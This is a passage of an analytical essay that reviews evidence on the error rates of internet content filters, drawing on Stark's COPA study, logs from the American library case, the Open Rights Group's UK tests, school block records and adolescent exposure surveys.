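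AOL's ratio stays high even after allowing for sampling error. At 18.4%, Stark's lower 95% confidence limit for its overblocking rate on the Google sample, the filter would still block 18 clean pages for each adult page. A better reason for caution is that an index counts every page once, however few people open it. Blocking a page that nobody requests inconveniences no one, so the 22-to-one ratio describes the contents of the index, not the block notices a family would see.

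### Pages that people search for

Stark's samples of search results better reflected what people see. Adult pages made up 1.7% of the results for the sampled queries, weighted by how often people typed them, and 14.1% of the results for the most popular queries. AOL's filter had the lowest underblocking rate in all three settings below.

| Pages tested | Adult share | Adult missed | Clean blocked | Clean blocked per adult blocked | Wrong share of blocks |
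|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google index | 1.1% | 8.9% | 22.6% | 22 | 96% |
| Results of sampled searches | 1.7% | 6.2% | 12.5% | 7.6 | 88% |
| Results of most popular searches | 14.1% | 1.3% | 19.6% | 1.1 | 52% |

The ratios for searches come from Stark. The formula gives 7.7 and 1.2 from the rounded rates, and the small differences from Stark's figures may come from results that were neither adult nor clean. The fall from 22 to about one is almost entirely due to the base rate. If AOL's filter had made errors at the same rates on popular searches as on the Google index, the ratio would still have dropped to 1.5.

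The error rates also changed, for some products by a lot. Norton's custom setting missed 58% of the adult pages in the Google index but 10% of those in popular search results. Every configuration missed a smaller share of adult pages in popular search results than in either index, which fits Edelman's suspicion in the library case that filter companies knew the popular pornography best. Overblocking, however, was often higher on popular searches. SafeEyes blocked 3.3% of the clean pages in the Google index and 16.5% of the clean results of popular searches. Many of the popular searches returned pornography, so their clean results may have resembled it more closely, but the published figures can't confirm that.

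Counting errors by page also makes a filter look better than counting by search, because one search returns several pages. About 6% of the sampled searches had an adult page among their first ten results. AOL's filter missed only 6.2% of the adult pages, but it let at least one through in 15.6% of those searches. Cyber Patrol let at least one through in 65.6%. A parent worried about a single explicit image would care more about the rate per search.

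### Both sides change places

By the time of the trial, the ACLU was praising filters and the government was criticising them. "Filters are more than 90 percent effective, according to Stark," the ACLU's lawyer Chris Hansen told the Associated Press in November 2006. Most of the filters exceeded 90 percent on popular searches, but only AOL's did on the random index pages, where it also blocked nearly a quarter of the clean pages.

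Four years earlier, in the library case, the ACLU had argued against filters. Its *Plaintiffs' Joint Proposed Findings of Fact* described them as "fundamentally unable" to block only illegal material without also blocking protected speech. It put the number of wrongly blocked pages in evidence at between 4,300 and 6,300, said these were a small fraction of the total, and added that filters also missed a substantial amount of what the law covered. The Justice Department had also reversed its position, since it had used eTesting Labs' favourable results to defend filters in the library case.

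The ACLU's two positions can be reconciled. The library law imposed filters on people, so wrong blocks were the injury the plaintiffs claimed. In the COPA case, filters were a voluntary alternative to a criminal law, so how much pornography they caught mattered most. Ozer (2009) drew this distinction for the ACLU of Northern California in *Internet Filters: Voluntary OK, Not Government-Mandated*. She conceded that some filters might overblock as much as 20% of all internet content, and argued that parents could choose to accept this but the government should not impose it. The distinction is legally sound, but it also let each side quote the error rate that helped its case and say less about the other rate.

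Judge Lowell Reed struck down COPA in March 2007. He wrote that the government's own study showed all but the worst filters to be far more effective than the law would be (quoted in ACLU, 2007). Reed considered underblocking the more serious error in this case because a parent can unblock a page. He declined to rely on the overblocking rates because some of the settings covered more than pornography. AOL offered only age settings, and its Mature Teen setting was also meant to block violent content. This is a good reason not to treat AOL's 22.6% overblocking rate as pure software error, but it is less convincing for MSN's "Pornography" setting, which blocked almost as many clean pages in the Google sample.

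Random sampling left open which population of pages mattered. About half of the adult pages in the two indexes were on foreign sites, and Hansen argued from this that COPA could be at most half effective. But only about 12% of the adult pages in the results of sampled searches were foreign, so the government could reply that the pornography people found was mostly American. According to Stark's notes, around 90% of the free foreign pages had commercial ties to the United States.

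### Filters at British internet providers

Stark apologised for "stale data" when he presented the results of *The Effectiveness of Internet Content Filters* (2011) to a workshop. Newer measurements came from Britain, where the government had persuaded internet providers in 2013 to ask every customer whether to turn on a filter. In *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters*, Rowe and King (2015) tested filters from eight broadband and mobile companies. King worked for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. The group had subscribed to each provider, left its filter on the default setting, and sent web addresses through the connection to see which it blocked. By the end of March 2015 the system had made about 6.3 million requests.

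Nobody could read that many pages, so Rowe and King looked up each address in DMOZ, a volunteer-maintained web directory, and compared its category there with the categories each provider said it blocked. If a provider said it blocked tobacco, for instance, its filter should have blocked anything DMOZ listed under tobacco.

| Provider | Forbidden addresses missed | Acceptable addresses blocked | Wrong share of blocks |
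|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 38% | 0.6% | 58% |
| TalkTalk | 82% | 0.5% | 52% |
| O2 | 30% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Vodafone | 43% | 0.3% | 92% |

The abstract gives the range of overblocking as 2% to 6%, but the results table gives 0.002 to 0.006 (0.2% to 0.6%). The table's other statistics agree with the smaller figures, so the abstract's appear to be a decimal-point error. At first sight, the providers' results fit Stark's arithmetic closely. Vodafone's filter blocked only three in a thousand acceptable addresses, yet more than nine in ten of its blocks were wrong.

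The wrong shares are less reliable than they look, because they depend on how the DMOZ directory classified sites. Running the formula backwards from Vodafone's figures gives a base rate of about 0.05%, or one forbidden address in 2,000. That seems too low, since Stark had found pornography on one page in 90 and Vodafone said it also blocked dating and gambling sites. DMOZ had probably failed to mark many adult sites as adult, in which case some of the supposed mistakes were correct blocks. Rowe and King also found no DMOZ category for hate or self-harm, which the broadband filters were supposed to block, so correctly blocking such a site would normally have counted as a mistake. They nevertheless thought the bias made the filters look better than they were, because DMOZ had no entry for 15% of the addresses and they suspected that the filters did worse on those.

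The percentages describe a mixture of popular sites and suspected filtering mistakes, not a random sample of the web. The Open Rights Group began with the 100,000 most popular sites and then let the public submit more, and site owners had a reason to submit a page if they thought a filter was blocking it. Accuracy fell over the period, especially at the broadband companies, and Rowe and King attribute this to the less mainstream sites that people submitted as the project became better known.

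Individual errors don't depend on how the sites were sampled. BT blocked a site that helped gay and transgender people stop smoking, presumably because it discussed tobacco, and Sky and O2 blocked a support site for men who had suffered abuse. Corrections were also slow. At Vodafone, the most common time between a block and its removal was about five months (3,600 hours). The system checked each address only every 45 days, so some of those blocks may have ended several weeks earlier than recorded.

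## Records of web filters in use

Libraries, schools and internet providers keep logs of what their filters block. Unlike a tester's list or a random sample of the web, a log covers pages that people tried to open. To get an error rate from it, someone has to decide which blocks were wrong and what counts as one block. In the American library case, two experts counted blocks differently and got very different results from the same logs.

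### Sites or requests

The Justice Department hired Cory Finnell, a data analyst, to study logs from three public libraries that used filters. Finnell had spent more than a year building a reporting tool for N2H2. He set out to review every blocked site and judge each by the vendor's category definitions. Geoffrey Nunberg, a Stanford linguist who testified for the libraries and patrons, challenged his results. Heins and colleagues summarise both reports.

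| Library and filter | Log period, 2001 | Blocked sites reviewed | Judged wrong by Finnell | Finnell's wrong share | Nunberg's wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Washington (Cyber Patrol) | August | 836 | 53 | 6% | over 50% |
| Westerville, Ohio (Websense) | 1–3 October | 185 | 27 | 15% | over 50% |
| Greenville, South Carolina (N2H2) | 2–15 August | 1,674 | 154 | 9% | at least 20% |

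According to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, which heard the case, Cyber Patrol blocked 2,812 requests in Tacoma that month. Finnell reduced each address to the website that hosted the page, so multiple requests for pages on one site counted as a single block, even if they came from different patrons. That left 895 sites. He could not open 59 of them, and he and three assistants judged that 53 of the other 836 (6.3%) had been blocked by mistake.

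Finnell had counted each blocked site once, but Nunberg counted every blocked request, so 40 requests for pages on one site counted as 40 blocks. The wrongly blocked sites made up a small share of the list but a large share of the refusals, because patrons had requested many different pages on them.

If Nunberg used all 2,812 requests and kept Finnell's verdicts, the 53 wrongly blocked sites must have drawn more than 1,406 requests for over half the total to be wrong blocks. That is an average of more than 26 requests per site, compared with fewer than two for the other 842 sites. Such a gap is plausible because a popular harmless site will keep attracting requests. The wrong blocks that the ACLU listed from Finnell's logs included a juggling site and a page of links called bored.com in the Tacoma logs, and *Sports Illustrated* in the Greenville logs.

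Finnell's method is better for judging how accurate a vendor's list is, and Nunberg's for judging how far a patron should trust a block notice. Neither expert counted how many patrons the filter had wrongly refused, and the number of blocked requests can't be used as that count because one patron could have generated several blocks by opening a single page with several pictures. One of the blocked addresses in Greenville's log, for example, was an image file of the Volkswagen logo.

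An earlier count from Tacoma is hard to reconcile with Nunberg's. David Biek, head librarian at the main branch, randomly sampled 786 addresses from the 3,733 blocks logged in October 2000. He judged 2% of them wrongly blocked by Cyber Patrol's definitions and 4% by the library's own policy. If those blocks were individual requests, the share of wrong blocks rose from 4% or less to over 50% in ten months, with the same filter and categories. One or two busy sites could cause such a change. Biek may also have judged his own library's filter leniently, but nobody could check because he kept no raw data.

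The experts also disagreed about the sites blocked in Greenville. Nunberg thought many of the blocks Finnell had accepted were mistakes, including those on an Icelandic internet provider and *The Journal of Contemporary Obituaries*, and he doubted that Finnell had looked at every site. Finnell usually judged a site by its default page, sometimes with a few others, and not necessarily by the page the patron had wanted. The vendors' reviewers worked in much the same way, so his check would tend to miss errors caused by rating a whole site by its default page.

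Finnell also calculated a lower figure for Greenville by excluding mistakes that N2H2 had corrected in later updates. This reduced his count of wrong blocks from 154 to 87. The District Court reported the resulting rate of 5.4% without mentioning the adjustment. Nunberg and Edelman both objected that updates can also add mistakes, and Finnell had looked only for corrections.

The judges accepted Finnell's rates only as minimums, partly because patrons who knew about the filter might have avoided borderline sites. However, those patrons probably avoided obvious pornography too, which would have removed correct blocks from the log and raised the share of wrong ones. The judges' better reason was that he counted repeated requests as one. He also conceded under cross-examination that some sites he had classified as correctly blocked contained only harmless material. He said the sites must have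 changed since his review, but he had saved no copies.

A filter with a low error rate can still wrongly block many requests. According to the ACLU, Finnell conceded that, by his own estimates, filters in every American library would wrongly block millions of requests a year.

Logs are less useful for finding what a filter missed. Tacoma recorded only blocked requests, so Finnell could not look for misses there. In the other two libraries, he sampled sites the filter had let through and found that it should have blocked one of 159 in one library and three of 254 in the other. Both figures use the misleading denominator described earlier, and patrons who expected a block may not have tried the pages most likely to expose a miss.

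Resnick, hired by a library system in a later case, found that patrons tended to visit sites that were more popular than those in a random sample of web domains, and that the filter made fewer errors on popular sites. This is compatible with Nunberg's result, because a vendor can rate nearly all popular sites correctly and the few it gets wrong can still cause most of its wrong refusals.

### Four vendors, four lists

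A library's log can reveal mistakes only on pages that its patrons requested, whereas Edelman searched for mistakes directly. He compiled his list of 6,777 blocked pages by running about 500,000 addresses, mostly from the non-pornographic parts of Yahoo's directory, through four filters set to block sexual material and nudity. Lawyers for the libraries and patrons advised him on sites to add or leave out. N2H2 blocked 4,961 of the listed pages, Websense 2,188, Cyber Patrol 1,982 and SmartFilter 1,590. The four filters had only 398 blocked pages in common, or 6% of the list.

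Edelman also reported that 5,390 pages, about 80%, were on only one vendor's list, but that number is too high. His counts of pages blocked by one, two, three and four filters add up to 7,695, 918 more than the number of pages he found. The breakdowns for N2H2 and SmartFilter match those filters' totals, but the ones for Cyber Patrol and Websense do not. If the errors are only in the counts of pages blocked by Cyber Patrol alone, by Websense alone, or by just those two, the correct number is 4,249, or 63%.

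The vendors would have agreed more often on a list that included ordinary pornography, which Edelman had tried to leave out. Still, all four filters blocked 398 of the same pages. If each had picked its pages at random from the 500,000, there would almost certainly have been no page that all four blocked. Some of the 398 may have been correct blocks. Others may be pages that every vendor's software misclassified because of their wording, or mistakes that spread when one company bought another's list.

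Joseph Janes, a professor of library science, took a random sample of Edelman's list to find out how many of the pages belonged in a library. He recruited 16 reviewers, mostly current or former students at his school, who assessed 699 sites. Two reviewers looked at each site, and Janes counted it as suitable if both approved it, as they did for 243 sites. Five more experienced reviewers then considered the rest and approved another 231. In all, 474 sites, or 68%, passed. The reviewers rejected 165 and could not find 60.

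The government objected that only rejected sites got a second review. This mattered because nearly half of the approvals came in that second round, when reviewers were also told to accept commercial sites that a shopper might find useful. The panel's standard also differed from Finnell's, since a library might want a site that the vendor had correctly labeled as containing nudity. Edelman had also chosen his pages because a block on them was likely to be wrong. So Janes's 68% and Finnell's 6% do not contradict each other. The judges discounted the panel's figure somewhat but still concluded that at least a few thousand of the blocks were wrong by any of the standards in dispute.

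Edelman published the full list of pages in *Sites Blocked by Internet Filtering Programs*, and his server's records showed that an employee of SurfControl, which made Cyber Patrol, had visited the results. That visit may explain why Cyber Patrol had unblocked 93% of the pages it had blocked by the time he retested them. The District Court applied that percentage to all 6,777 pages and inferred that the company had admitted to 6,302 mistakes. But Cyber Patrol had blocked only 1,982 of the pages, and 93% of those is about 1,840. The plaintiffs' lawyers, including the ACLU's, had made the same error in nearly the same words in their proposed findings, and it seems to be the source of their upper estimate of 6,300 wrongly blocked pages.

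The smaller number is still a high rate of correction, but SurfControl removed these blocks only after a researcher had spent months finding them and posted them online.

### Errors that nobody reports

Few library patrons asked for sites to be unblocked. Greenville's library received 28 requests in about 19 months, although Finnell had counted 154 wrongly blocked sites there in two weeks. Westerville's received fewer than ten in about three years. The judges attributed the low numbers to patrons' reluctance to ask rather than to the filters' accuracy. They believed a witness who said he would have been too embarrassed to ask a librarian to turn off a filter while he researched breast cancer treatments for his mother. Patrons with limited computer time had another reason not to ask, since a decision could take from a day to a week.

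A lack of complaints also misled officials in Britain. A working group on overblocking reported in 2015 that no website owner had reported a wrong block through Internet Matters, a body funded by the four largest broadband providers. The Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* (2019) describes the group's own reporting tool, which used the testing system that Rowe and King had drawn on. From 2017, people used the tool to send providers 1,881 unblock requests, and more than 1,300 succeeded. The system had by then tested over 35 million domains and found more than 760,000 that at least one network blocked.

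People complain about the blocks that look like mistakes, so the 69% success rate for complaints is not an error rate for all blocks. The subjects of the complaints also depend on who was looking for mistakes. Only a little over a quarter of the requests in 2018 came from the owners or users of the blocked sites. The tool showed volunteers lists of probable mistakes, and its priorities included charities, advice lines and counselling services. This helps explain why counselling, support and mental health sites made up 122 of the 857 domains that the group classified. Still, the providers agreed to unblock 98 such sites, which is good evidence that those blocks were wrong.

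A test of about 9,000 Scottish charities' websites better shows how often filters block harmless sites, because the Open Rights Group did not choose the sites because they were blocked. Around 50 of them, or 0.6%, were blocked by at least one provider. One was a service for young women who had survived rape and sexual abuse. In meetings, providers had told the group that they misclassified only 0.01% of sites. Even that rate would mean about 2,300 mistakes among the 23 million sites tested on BT's network. Rowe and King's overblocking rates, though flawed, were 20 to 60 times as high.

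Britain's four mobile networks disagreed about what to block even though they all follow the same classification framework, from the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC). Of the 173,924 addresses that at least one network blocked, all four blocked 72,335, or 42%. The Open Rights Group regards each of the rest as an error, either by the networks that blocked the address or by those that allowed it. Some of the disagreement could come from out-of-date tests, because the group could not regularly recheck every site.

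Complaining to a provider did not always get a site unblocked. In 2018 providers took eight days on average to answer, and Vodafone averaged 21. They never answered 294 of 1,072 reports, about half of which the group thought should have led to an unblocking. One provider insisted on classing the website of Feeld, a dating app for polyamorous couples, as pornography because it catered to "alternative sexual preferences", though it contained no pornography. Mobile customers could appeal to the BBFC, but broadband customers had no way to appeal. BT sent an automatic reply saying that an outside supplier handled the filter and that BT was not involved.

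Some of these blocks reflected policy rather than error. The British filters covered alcohol, drugs and other subjects as well as pornography, so a filter that blocked a wine merchant might have been working as its vendor intended. The Open Rights Group attributes such blocks to overly broad categories and separates them from misclassified sites, such as a church in Woking or a charity for homeless people. The filters also applied the alcohol category inconsistently, blocking specialist wine merchants but allowing supermarkets that sold the same bottles.

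### What school administrators chose to block

American schools were legally required to block only certain images. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) used records from 16 districts in 11 states to examine what else schools blocked. The filters had logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in about a month. The most common categories included games, social media, advertising, entertainment, streaming and search engines. Pornography and nudity did not make the top ten in any of the 13 districts that released categories, and made the top 20 in only two.

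Like Nunberg's count, the total counts blocked requests, not people. It includes advertisements and images that a student might not notice were missing. Fort Worth's five most frequently blocked domains were Spotify, Facebook, TikTok, Roku and Instagram, and some of those requests probably came from apps or devices that retried automatically. Pornography's low rank also does not show how much of it students would have opened without a filter.

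The Markup's journalists wrote to 26 school districts, according to *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools*. They began with the 15 that had banned the most library books in the 2022–23 school year, then added eight that used a filter called iboss, which could produce a simple report, and three for other reasons. Ten districts refused, nearly all citing cybersecurity. Because the districts were not a random sample, the results show what some schools block but not how common such blocking is nationally.

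The records do show how far districts went beyond pornography.

| Label on the blocked sites | Districts that blocked some of them |
|---|---|
| Social media, social networking or friendship | 12 |
| Health | 9 |
| Sex education or abortion | 8 |
| Human sexuality (LGBTQ+ sites) | 1 |

Some of the blocks in these counts may not have applied to the districts' own students. Schools set different rules for students, staff and guests, and the records did not identify which kind of user made each request. Officials in the Rockwood district in Missouri and Manatee County in Florida said that only guests were blocked from sites such as cdc.gov and merriam-webster.com. The Markup confirmed with districts and students that the blocks it highlighted applied to the districts' own students, but it left guests' blocks in the total. Some guests were also students, such as visitors at a debate tournament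 trying to do their homework.

Separating a filter's mistake from an administrator's choice requires comparing the blocked site with the definition of the category that blocked it. Rockwood's filter, ContentKeeper, blocked middle school students from the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people. ContentKeeper's "human sexuality" category includes support sites for LGBTQ+ people, so the software did what the district asked. Correcting the rating of one site would not have changed the policy. In Fort Worth, the filter blocked sites labelled "education" about 3,800 times in two days. Those blocks were probably also policy choices, because the filter had classified the sites as educational rather than mistaking them for pornography.

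Only five districts released both the addresses and the categories of blocked sites, so the records cannot show what proportion of blocks were mistakes. Forsyth County in Georgia, one of the five, blocked relatively few categories, but its filter still stopped videos about Picasso, a physics lesson and children's songs about the days of the week, seemingly in error rather than by policy.

Administrators could not always know what they were choosing to block, because vendors treated the contents of each category as a trade secret. Securly, a filter in more than 20,000 schools, has a "sexual content" category that covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy but is not meant to include pornography. An administrator who relied on the name could easily block the wrong material. Seattle did not block the category. Heins and colleagues describe earlier tests by the programmer Seth Finkelstein in which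 the filter Bess blocked Google's entire image search when an administrator had switched on only "pornography", "nudity" or "swimsuits". Bess also blocked translation and anonymity sites under an undocumented rule that customers could not then turn off.

Vendors also made their own policy choices. Peacefire copied anti-gay statements from the websites of four prominent conservative groups onto four small, free web pages and anonymously submitted the pages to Websense. The company agreed to block three of them as hate speech. When it learned where the statements came from, it declined to block the groups' own sites. An administrator who selected the hate speech category would not have known about that exception.

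The Manatee school district's technology chief told The Markup that filters now categorise the web well and that few teachers ask for a site to be unblocked. He may be right about the filters, but the small number of requests is poor evidence of their accuracy, because Manatee and nine of the other districts gave students no way to appeal. Three more districts accepted requests only through teachers, and another three let students ask directly. Rockwood, which let students ask directly, unblocked the Trevor Project for high school students after individual requests.

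Changing a whole category took more than a request. After the ACLU began a campaign in 2011, the vendors iboss and Lightspeed removed their categories for LGBTQ+ sites, but ContentKeeper and Securly still had such categories in 2024. In Katy, Texas, a student filed a formal grievance over ContentKeeper's "human sexuality" category. District administrators ruled against the student, who then won on appeal to the school board. The board opened the category to high school students but left it blocked for younger children.

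## Surveys of exposure, workarounds and self-restraint

A filter can block nearly all the pornography that reaches it and still make little difference to a teenager whose friend has an unfiltered phone. This doesn't show up in tests or block logs, which cover only what reaches the filter. Several researchers have asked young people what they saw, whether they got round the filter, and whether it got in the way of their schoolwork. Hardly anyone has measured whether filters lead people to stop looking for things.

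### Exposure in filtered and unfiltered homes

*Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), by Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute, uses interviews from a 2015 survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Interviewers visited 515 adolescents aged 12 to 15 and spoke separately to a caregiver of each. Of the caregivers, 115 said they used their internet provider's filter for the whole household, 277 said they did not, and 123 did not know. About one in seven adolescents reported having at least one of seven bad experiences online in the past year.

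Adolescents in filtered homes were no less likely to report any of the seven experiences. For each one, Przybylski and Nash calculated a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well the hypotheses "no protection" and "protection" predicted the answers. The factors ranged from 1.4 to 12.3 in favour of "no protection". The researchers treated anything below 3 as equivocal, so their claim of "convincing evidence" that filters did not work fits only some of the seven experiences.

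The study was also a weak test of whether filters do what they are meant to do. Only 2% of the adolescents, or about ten, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable. If filters had no effect, about two of those ten would have lived in the 115 filtered homes. A perfect filter would have reduced that number only from two to zero, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Web filters also can't stop several of the other experiences, such as impersonation or losing money to a cheat. Adolescents in filtered homes felt pressure to send photos or personal information more often than the others did, but this may be luck. Seven independent tests have about a 30% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even when no real differences exist.

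The same researchers asked about sexual material directly in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018). The first half of the paper uses a 2010 survey of 25 countries, mostly in the European Union, with usable answers from 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16. In interviews, 23% of parents said they blocked or filtered some types of website. The children wrote down what they had seen in the past year and sealed their answers in an envelope.

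Przybylski and Nash summarised the results as a "number needed to filter", which is how many households must use a filter for one more adolescent to avoid seeing the material during the year. It equals one divided by the difference between the two risks. They adapted it from the "number needed to treat" in medicine, which is how many patients must take a treatment for one more to benefit.

For example, 1,737 of 10,014 adolescents in homes without a filter (17.3%) had seen images or video of someone naked, compared with 367 of 3,162 in homes with one (11.6%). If the filters caused the whole difference of 5.74 percentage points, about 17 households (1 / 0.0574) would have to filter for a year to spare one adolescent. In about 14 of the other 16 households, the adolescent would not have seen nudity even without a filter, and in the remaining two the adolescent would see it despite the filter.

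The same calculation gives these results for the other kinds of material. The last column is the difference as a share of the risk in unfiltered homes.

| Material seen in the past year | Homes without a filter | Homes with a filter | Number needed to filter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 33% |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 32% |
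| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 33% |
| Sex shown in a violent way | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 35% |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 29% |

The number needed to filter ranges from 17 to 77 across the four kinds of material, but filtered homes had about a third less exposure to each kind. The number is high for violent material mainly because few adolescents saw any. Przybylski and Nash had decided that a useful filter should need fewer than ten households. No filter could have met that standard for violent material, since even one that blocked all of it would have had to cover 27 households to spare one adolescent. Whether 17 is too many depends on the filter's price and how many pages it wrongly blocks for the other 16 families.

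But a third is probably an overestimate of the filters' effect, because the comparison doesn't account for age. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to filter as parents of 16-year-olds (28.7% against 14.7%), and 11-year-olds were much less likely to have seen any of the material (7.5% against 35.4%). If filters had no effect and the survey had equal numbers of children at each age, the paper's figures for each age would still put exposure at about 21.7% in unfiltered homes and 18.6% in filtered ones. Age alone could therefore account for nearly half of the 6.7-point gap in the table's last row.

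### The British follow-up

For the second half of the paper, Przybylski and Nash surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and a caregiver of each. They preregistered the study by publishing their analysis plan before collecting data, so they could not later choose the comparison that looked best. They had reason to expect a larger effect than in 2010, because British providers now filtered new connections by default and mobile networks had filters too. Of the caregivers, 49% said they used a filter.

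Over the previous six months, 191 of 485 adolescents in filtered homes (39.4%) had seen at least one of the four kinds of material, compared with 178 of 455 (39.1%) in homes without a filter. Przybylski and Nash call this conclusive evidence that filters were not effective. It does count against the ten-point reduction they had set as their standard, but the margin of error on the difference is about six points either way, so a smaller benefit is possible. Adolescents in filtered homes were 3.9 points less likely to have seen nudity, which is compatible with no effect and also with the 5.7-point difference in the European data.

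The pattern reversed for violent pornography, which about 13.6% of adolescents in filtered homes had seen, compared with 7.0% in unfiltered ones. The filters probably didn't cause this difference, but a child's behaviour could lead to a filter. A parent who finds violent pornography on a child's phone may then turn on the filter, and the survey would count the household as filtered and the child as exposed. If many parents filter because of a problem, the other comparisons will also understate how much filters protect. Parents who filter may also supervise their children more closely, which would make filters look more effective than they are. Neither survey can separate these effects because nobody assigned the filters at random.

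Both surveys also relied on self-reports. Nearly a quarter of the caregivers in the 2015 interviews did not know whether they had a filter, and some of the others may have been wrong. The adolescents reported what they had seen anywhere, including at school or on a friend's phone. Questions worded for children, such as whether they had seen "someone naked", could also cover health information or a film. Przybylski and Nash recommend randomised trials, and in their earlier paper they suggest recruiting households as they sign up for internet service.

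Earlier surveys were just as inconsistent. Przybylski and Nash cite two, by Mitchell and colleagues (2003) and Fleming and colleagues (2006), that found no relationship between home filters and whether adolescents came across inappropriate material. Two others, by Wolak and colleagues (2007) and Ybarra and colleagues (2009), used data from 2005 and found some protection, though Przybylski and Nash consider that evidence tentative.

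The results from 2005 and 2018 could both be right. Ybarra and colleagues studied software on the home computer, which probably accounted for much more of a child's time online before smartphones. They also asked about unwanted exposure, whereas the British survey covered both wanted and unwanted exposure. A filter may well protect a child who mistypes an address but do nothing to stop a 15-year-old who is looking for pornography. The British survey could not have isolated that benefit.

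### Getting round the filter

In the 2015 interviews, 49 of the adolescents (9.6%) said they knew how to unset a filter. Przybylski and Nash expected filters to protect this group less and found no evidence that they did. But if those 49 were as likely as the rest to live in a filtered home, only about 11 did, too few to settle the question. The interviewers also didn't ask whether the adolescents had actually unset a filter.

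American high school students report far more circumvention. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports the results of online surveys for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns on privacy and civil rights online. Between June and August 2024, CDT surveyed national samples of 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12, 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 1,028 parents. Of the teachers, 97% said their school filtered the internet. CDT's slides for *Out of Step* give answers about the 2023–24 school year from respondents who knew of a filter.

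| What happened during the year | Teachers, about their students | Students, about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked something needed for an assignment | 71% | 68% |
| This happened three or more times | 46% | 46% |
| Used a workaround | 75% | 62% |
| Did so three or more times | 57% | 38% |

Of the teachers, 75% reported workarounds among their students, but a teacher could truthfully do so because of one student in a class of thirty. The students' own figure of 62% is a better guide to how common workarounds are, though some students may not have admitted using one. It is still more than six times the share of British adolescents who said they could unset a filter. The American students were mostly older, and getting past a school's filter can be as simple as using a phone's own connection.

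CDT concludes in its slides that workarounds make filters "ineffective", but the survey answers don't support a claim that strong. Many students were blocked repeatedly in the same year, so the filters worked at least some of the time. CDT's results also don't show what the students were trying to reach. Social media is a likely target, since 73% of teachers said their school blocked it but only 35% of students thought schools should. By contrast, about four in five students agreed that schools should block explicit material. Using a workaround to open Instagram defeats the school's policy but not the purpose of CIPA.

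Some students work around filters to do schoolwork. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* describes a Spanish class in Northern California in which the school's filter blocked every link the teacher had chosen from the broadcaster Telemundo. Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old in the class, still reads what she wants. She told the reporters that she now avoids her school laptop and does homework on her own computer, away from the school's Wi-Fi, whenever she can.

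Not every student has a second computer. In CDT's 2023 survey, according to The Markup, 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said filters could make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50% in lower-poverty schools. Catherine Ross, an emeritus law professor at George Washington University, told The Markup that some students have internet access only through their school. The students whose teachers most often report this problem therefore probably include those least able to get around the filters.

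Education Week (2023) reported that nearly three in four students in CDT's survey that year said filters had made assignments harder to complete. The 2024 figure was 68%, but filters had not necessarily improved, because that figure measured being blocked from something necessary, a stricter test than finding the work harder. The next edition, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), is mainly about schools' use of AI. CDT's announcement lists other topics, including student monitoring, deepfakes and the privacy of transgender and immigrant students, but not web filters.

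Laird told The Markup that the results raised the question of whether filters do more harm than good. CDT's survey measured some of the harm but not the benefit, since it did not ask how much pornography students would have seen without a filter. More recently, aides at the Federal Communications Commission, which is reviewing its subsidies for school internet access, told The Washington Times (2026) that nearly one in four teenagers report watching pornography during the school day, much of it on school-issued devices that the subsidies paid for. Schools that take those subsidies must run a filter, so either the filters missed this material or the students got past them. The figure doesn't show which happened, and it includes no comparison with unfiltered schools.

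Supporters of stricter controls on pornography make some of the same criticisms as CDT. Tutor (2025), in *Parents' Survey*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that filters often fail to block obscene content, that children can disable them, and that some of the devices children use have no filter. She also concedes that filters can block too much material about medical treatment, drugs and relationships.

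### Subjects that people stop looking for

Filters may also have a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful searches because they expect to be blocked, watched or punished. This is harder to measure than wrong blocks or workarounds, because logs don't record searches that people never make.

Most of the usual evidence about people's experience of filters concerns obstruction. The studies that Heins and colleagues collected include one from the ACLU in Rhode Island and Lynn Sutton's doctoral dissertation on high school students researching term papers. A student who runs into a block page, or a library patron who asks staff to unblock a page and is refused, has tried to read something and failed. Either may then give up on the subject or choose a safer one next time, which would be self-restraint, but the block and the refusal are not evidence that they did. If anything, the patron's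 request is evidence that the filter did not deter them.

The American library case came closer to documenting self-restraint. The judges reasonably doubted Finnell's sample because they suspected that patrons had avoided borderline sites, but nobody counted any such avoided visits. The witness who would have been too embarrassed to ask a librarian to turn off the filter is better evidence because he was describing his own restraint. But he was only one person, and his embarrassment would have kept him from making the request, not from looking for the information. Similar embarrassment may explain why so few other patrons asked, but impatience or having another computer at home could also explain it.

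CDT's survey measured whether people expect certain subjects to be blocked, which is one condition for a chilling effect. Among students whose schools used a filter, 51% agreed that it was more likely to block content about sexual orientation than other content, and 48% thought the same about reproductive health. Teachers were less likely to agree about sexual orientation (42%) and about as likely to agree about reproductive health (46%). Students who believe this have a reason not to search for those subjects, though some presumably came to believe it because they had searched and been blocked. CDT does not report whether the belief led any students to give up on a subject.

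Even if students did avoid these subjects, the filter might not be the main cause. A gay student may avoid personal searches on a school laptop more out of worry about who will read them than about being blocked. In the same survey, 88% of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity. At schools that did, 18% of LGBTQ+ students and 10% of other students said monitoring had led to someone outing them or another student as LGBTQ+. Of the LGBTQ+ students, 38% were comfortable with monitoring, compared with 60% of the others.

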